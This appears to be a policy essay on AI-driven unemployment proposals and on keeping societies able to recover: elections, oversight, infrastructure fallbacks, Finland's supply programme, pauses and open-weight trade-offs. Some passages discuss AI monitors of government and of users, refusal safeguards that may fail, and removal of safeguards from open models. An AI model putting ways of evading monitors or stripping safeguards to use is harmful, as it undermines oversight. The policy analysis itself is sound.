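In the United States, members of Congress had introduced a series of bills by October 2026, many of them aimed at creating training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) describes the flood of proposals as "a soup, not a plan". These are some of the main ones, along with two measures that had already started:

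| Measure | What it would do | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Pay unemployment benefits for 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent | Senator Ron Wyden introduced it in October |
| Token tax bill | Fund jobs in construction and care if AI causes mass unemployment | Representative Greg Casar introduced it in August |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Make the AI industry pay for training and a stronger safety net | Senator Mark Kelly had introduced it by September |
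| Accounts for newborns | Give children a small investment | Already law |
| Raise Us | Spend $500 million on helping workers change jobs | Launched in 2026 |

Wyden's bill would double the usual maximum of 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, as Blake reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026). That would still be modest by European standards, since Denmark pays benefits for up to two years. The idea of extending benefits automatically predates the recent concern about AI layoffs. Senator Bennet's office (2025) had already described a bill that would add weeks whenever unemployment rose.

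Casar's bill would tax AI tokens to pay for public jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care, as Osmonbekov explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). These jobs could preserve incomes even if private employers no longer needed people. But they would need funding for as long as the shock lasted, and a token tax is an unreliable source. The fund in Senator Mark Kelly's bill would support training and paid work that leads to a qualification, according to endorsements in his office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

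AI companies have made proposals too. OpenAI has called for higher taxes on capital, possibly including AI profits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 per cent levy on revenue from AI use. Anthropic says it would support rules that slow displacement if unemployment reached about 10 per cent, provided the rules applied to every company. That condition makes sense because a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals. But companies that support a tax or a rule in principle can still oppose the details when Congress writes the law.

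Raise Us, a fund led by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, has partners including Anthropic and Bank of America. In Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*, Raimondo argues against both a basic income and slowing AI down, and wants better training and help with changing jobs instead. The fund's $500 million would come to about $72 for each of the 6.9 million Americans who were unemployed in November 2026.

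Most of these measures would help people through a temporary shock. The newborns' accounts could still help if wages never recovered, but the oldest of those children will not turn 18 until 2043.

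## Which political and technical choices keep a society able to recover?

To recover from a breakdown, a society has to keep its essential services, its ability to correct mistakes, and enough time to act before the damage becomes permanent. Benefits help people only while banks can pay them out and shops have food to sell, and voters must be able to remove the government to correct a failed policy. Most measures that protect these conditions are cheap compared with replacing lost wages, but some conflict with each other.

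### The power to correct mistakes

Elections have to work when computers fail. Officials can count paper ballots by hand, and nearly all American votes already leave a paper record. A greater danger is that a government uses a crisis to put off the vote. Britain postponed the general election due in 1940 until 1945, but Parliament had to approve each extra year. Canada's Emergencies Act also puts a time limit on special powers. When the government first used it, against blockades in February 2022, the powers would have lapsed after 30 days, and the government gave them up after nine. Such limits fail if a government can get rid of the body that enforces them. When the German parliament cancelled an emergency decree in July 1930, the president dissolved parliament.

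Courts and legislatures also need to keep up with an executive that uses AI. Some companies train their models to refuse to help with a power grab, but Boaz Barak, in his Windows on Theory essay, expects this defence to fail. A model on a classified network sees only what its users show it and has no access to outside news. Military users will also want systems that follow predictable rules and rarely refuse. Barak would rather give strong AI to the people who oversee the government, including journalists and ordinary citizens. Officials can't hide wrongdoing from an AI monitor by handing over huge numbers of documents. Its operators can also erase its memory afterwards, so they could show it more secrets than they would show a human inspector.

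A parliamentary committee with 20 staff who each read 300 pages a day would need about 167 working days to read a million pages. An AI system could probably make a first pass in a day. The committee would still have to obtain the documents, check what the system finds and persuade a majority to act. It would also need its own budget and its own contract for AI, because otherwise the executive could cut off its access. Nobody has yet shown that oversight aided by AI can restrain a government that wants to escape it.

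Legal limits on AI in policing and the military would keep people in positions where they can refuse an order. A law could require an officer to approve every arrest, or a soldier to approve every use of lethal force. The European Union's AI Act restricts live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack. It does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes, which are the ones a would-be dictator would most want.

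A leader who already ignores the courts would ignore these limits too, so they have to take effect before then. An army that still relies on thousands of people can't replace them quickly. Anyone who tried would have to break the law openly while judges, voters and other soldiers could still respond.

Competition among AI providers protects the same freedom to refuse. If a court or newspaper can switch to another company, no single supplier can silence it by closing its account. This works only if customers can take their data with them and the rival companies don't all depend on the same cloud provider. But competition can also lead AI companies to cut corners on safety, and it drives the excess layoffs in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model.

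### Keeping essentials running

People can vote and go to court only if they have water and food. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American power, water and transport companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to manage its risks. These companies are coming to depend on AI, which itself depends on data centres, electricity and water. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails. *Load-Bearing* compares the adoption of AI to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

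The most direct protection is to practise working without the network. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to prepare to keep critical services going for three months with their vital systems cut off from the internet and all other networks. Operators first decide which equipment the service needs, then find the points where they can disconnect it, and they also prepare to rebuild it quickly. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has adopted the programme and published joint advice on isolation with the Australians in July (CISA, 2026). According to Cybersecurity Dive, the American version calls for isolated operation "for weeks to months", along with practice in replacing systems or running them by hand.

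Ukraine has shown that manual operation can restore power after a cyberattack. In December 2015 hackers took control of three regional electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. They could do this because the old switches still worked and enough staff knew how to use them. A utility whose AI runs in a distant data centre loses that AI when it disconnects from outside networks, so it needs either people who can take over or a smaller AI system on site.

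Spare parts matter for longer breakdowns. A large power transformer can take two years or more to arrive, even when factories and ports are working normally, so a country that loses several at once needs spares already in storage.

Varied software would limit the reach of a single fault. The CrowdStrike update of 2024 crashed only Windows computers, so an airline with some other machines could keep part of its work going. But variety costs money, since staff have to learn and maintain several systems. Uniformity can also help security. Barak points out that protecting many different systems might become partly a matter of securing and updating one common AI layer. That would make ordinary days safer but the worst failures more severe, and services that keep people alive should give more weight to the worst failures.

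The electricity grid also needs a tested restart plan, because most power stations need electricity to start. After a complete blackout, engineers begin with a few stations that can start alone, such as hydroelectric plants, use these to start others, and reconnect customers in small groups so that supply and demand stay balanced. Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power on 28 April 2025 and had restored almost all of it by the next morning. Electricity from France and Morocco helped, so the recovery is little guide to how long a restart would take if neighbouring countries had also lost power.

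Payment systems need backups for both data outages and banks that stop working. Since July 2026, Swedes have had wider options for buying essential goods with a physical card and PIN during data outages of up to seven days, according to the Riksbank's *Offline payments*. The Bank of Finland's *Securing daily payments* explains that Finnish banks regularly send details of customers' accounts and debit cards to a public authority. If a bank stops working for a long time, the authority can run those accounts itself, so that customers can still receive money, pay bills within Finland, use their cards and withdraw cash from certain machines.

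These fallbacks last for very different lengths of time:

| Essential | Country | How long the fallback should last |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments without a data connection | Sweden | Up to 7 days |
| Critical services cut off from all networks | Australia | 3 months |
| Grain for people to eat | Finland | At least 6 months |

Within one country, how long people could cope would often depend on which fallback ran out first. A water company that can run by hand for three months still has to pay its staff and suppliers, which it may be unable to do if the fallback for payments lasts only a week. Each industry may look well prepared on its own, so governments have to test several together.

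### Finland's programme

Finland does more of this than most countries. Its National Emergency Supply Agency coordinates companies and public authorities and has more than 50 projects under way, according to the agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025*. In 2025 its energy programme published guides to electricity shortages and emergency power and ran five cross-industry exercises. Other projects deal with spare parts, turning seawater into drinking water, and a ship that could quickly repair undersea cables and pipelines.

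A Finnish project would keep a network of food shops open during power cuts. Azernews' *Finland creates network of food stores operating in crisis situations* (2025) gives a planned total of 300 shops, some of which would also sell fuel. The state would pay for generators and the owners for the other extra costs. The shops could be up to 50 kilometres from customers in towns and 150 kilometres in the countryside, which could make them hard to reach if fuel is scarce. A trial was planned for 2026 in the south-eastern region of Kymenlaakso. The finance industry body Finance Finland (2026) recommends backup card and mobile payments for groceries, medicines and fuel, but its assessment leaves out emergency conditions, when people would most need the shops.

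The government also requires the National Emergency Supply Agency to store enough grain for at least six months of average consumption, according to the agency's *Procurement of additional grain for emergency stockpiles completed*. That would feed people through a long disruption to imports, but might not last until the next harvest. People would also need working mills, bakeries and lorries to turn the grain into food and deliver it.

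The programme had a mild test in 2026, when war in the Middle East disrupted trade. The National Emergency Supply Agency (2026) reported in April that Finland had enough fuel and grain but needed better access to fertiliser. The programme's record on cybersecurity is weaker. Interviews with 140 important companies showed that their defences were no better than in 2022, although cybercrime had increased.

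All this costs little. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Funding* puts the agency's running costs at about €25 million a year, and its expected 2026 income from a fee collected mainly on electricity use at about €66 million. Together that is about €16 per person in Finland, not counting companies' own spending or the value of stocks from earlier years. Finland is a small, rich country with high public trust and a long habit of preparing for war, so other countries might get less for the same money. The agency has also studied Ukraine, which has kept society working through years of attacks. It concluded that decentralised services and the ability to repair damage are especially important.

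### Buying time

Backups help a society survive a shock, but deploying AI more slowly could prevent one. Suppose AI replaces 20 per cent of a country's workers, and employers and training colleges can find new work for 3 per cent of the workforce each year. If the change takes two years, 14 per cent are still out of work at the end. If it takes ten years, the country can keep up throughout.

Barak points out that a "pause" could mean governments stopping companies from training new models, from improving old ones, or from using AI more widely. The difference matters a great deal for jobs, because if companies stop training new models but keep selling existing ones, employers can keep replacing workers with them. Barak thinks such a pause could even intensify competition, as companies rush to win customers before it ends.

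Staged deployment could require a water company to show that it can run without AI before relying on it, and to try the AI system in one district first. Schön and colleagues want assessments of environmental and systemic risks before companies release models or deploy them on a large scale, with independent checks instead of self-reporting. Staging gives people a chance to find problems while the old equipment is still there, but it only works if somebody has the authority to stop the next stage.

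Barak accepts that a pause could give safety research time to catch up, but doubts that governments would use it to adapt. They reacted quickly to Covid and slowly to climate change, and AI may look more like climate change because its harms are spread out and politically disputed. This is a serious objection to a pause on its own, but a weaker one to a pause with a deadline for particular work, such as installing manual controls or building a benefits system.

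The most detailed proposal for gaining time is the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its main elements as slower research, more transparency from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the project's Daniel Kokotajlo puts gaining time and total research transparency first among the plan's principles.

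*Total research transparency would be nice* argues that transparency would help outsiders find out which training methods are dangerous, so that companies could stop using them. It would also make it harder for one company to keep a large secret lead. To make cheating difficult, each country would know where the other's AI chips were. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), audited sites would hold at least 98.5 per cent of each side's chips. A country with 20 million chips could still have up to 300,000 elsewhere, enough for a substantial secret project. hardlyworking1 notes in *Executive summary* that the risk of such a project grows as the pause gets longer.

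Critics also object to how the plan would be run. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* praises its openness but complains that it has no procedures for making decisions. Inspectors might know where every chip was but have no agreed way to decide how it could be used. Others think tracking chips would lead to a surveillance state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* treats this as the kind of alarm that people in technology often raise about ordinary regulation. A register of chips in large data centres would reveal little about private citizens, but checking what the chips are doing is more intrusive, and Barak warns that very intrusive checks could themselves concentrate power.

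Plan A would do much less to slow the loss of jobs. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, compared with about half today. Employment would fall far more than it did in the Great Depression, in less than ten years. The plan would therefore need generous income policies from the start, and people would have to keep control of their governments without the power to strike.

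### Control or distribution

Plan A tries to combine control with wide access because each carries dangers. Barak describes the trade-off. If governments restrict AI to trusted users, criminals and terrorists find it harder to misuse, but the trusted users gain power over everyone else. Giving everyone access spreads both power and the ability to do harm more widely.

When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Users can remove its safeguards, and the company can't see what they do with it or take it back. If the company keeps the weights and sells access instead, it can watch for misuse and close accounts. A ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models could prevent some attacks, but it would make everyone depend on a few companies and on the governments that could give those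 companies orders.

A ban can lower the total chance of disaster but raise the chance of a permanent one. Suppose, for illustration, that without a ban there is a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack and a 1 per cent chance of a permanent dictatorship. A ban halves the first but raises the second to 1.5 per cent, so the total chance of disaster falls from 3 to 2.5 per cent. If society recovers from 95 per cent of such attacks but never from the dictatorship, the chance of permanent loss rises from 1.1 to 1.55 per cent. If the attack were an engineered disease that could kill nearly everyone, the ban could instead lower the chance of permanent loss.

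Smaller open models would also be useful in a breakdown, since a hospital or water company could run one without an internet connection. A narrow limit therefore makes more sense than a general ban. Governments could block the release of only those models that tests show would greatly help people make biological weapons. Barak regards even such restrictions mainly as a way to gain time, because open models keep improving. He would use that time to build other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting new viruses early.

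Barak prefers wide access with monitoring for the most capable models. He suggests that a North Korean intelligence officer might try a model that could only refuse a request, but would hesitate if the attempt could expose the whole plan. To protect privacy, AI systems could do the monitoring under strict rules about what they may report. Monitored access would preserve some of the benefits of distribution, though the company would still decide who had access. Barak's employer, OpenAI, sells this kind of access.

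### Resilience and institutional reform

It isn't clear which danger governments should fear more. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* lists the distribution of AI among its critical uncertainties and describes five possible futures that officials can use to test their policies. Manual controls, food reserves and independent courts would be useful in almost any of them.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so society can't rely only on making models safe or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They criticise two common positions. The first, held by many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics, is that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, which is why those critics concentrate on slowing it down. The second is that existing professions and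 rules should be protected from AI altogether.

Kapoor and his co-authors see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform. AI may find new drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials take years. They would keep the trials but ask how regulators could run them faster without making drugs less safe. A court could likewise look for ways to reduce its backlog. If it takes three years to hear a challenge to an automated decision, the damage may be done before the judge rules, so a faster procedure would restore some of the court's power over the government.

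These priorities are persuasive, but there is little evidence yet about which reforms work. The three have announced a new research organisation to study the question. Resilience also has a limit in an AI shock, because food stores and backup payments can carry people through a disruption but can't replace wages that never return.

### Irreversible steps

When the outcome of a choice is uncertain, being able to change course later is itself valuable. Suppose a city could save €10 million a year by removing the manual controls from its waterworks. It will know in three years whether the AI system is reliable, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it isn't. Keeping the controls until then would forgo €30 million in savings. If the city removes them now and the system proves unreliable, it must spend €200 million to put them back, an expected cost of €40 million. Waiting is €10 million cheaper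 on average. If the chance of failure were only 10 per cent, the expected cost would fall to €20 million, and removing the controls now would be cheaper on average.

Governments should therefore be more cautious about steps that are hard to undo, but not refuse them all. Publishing a model's weights, dismissing the last trained operators and handing control of an army to machines all deserve more caution than a trial that officials can stop next month. Lock-in deserves the most caution, because no amount of money could reverse it later.

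Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If a pause holds back a cure for ten years, people will die whom the cure could have saved. Kapoor and his co-authors give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are already safer than human drivers. A democracy that pauses while a dictatorship continues may permanently lose its advantage. Protective measures can also come too late. Pendleton and colleagues want companies to build resilience into their AI systems now because later changes could be prohibitively expensive.

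Governments therefore have to compare the permanent losses that could result from delaying AI systems and from deploying them. A ten-year delay to a medicine leads to deaths, but people can still develop the medicine afterwards, whereas a permanent dictatorship would also harm every later generation. That difference can justify delaying the most dangerous systems, but not every useful one. Paper ballots, spare transformers and manual controls rarely involve this trade-off, because a country can have them without delaying medicines.
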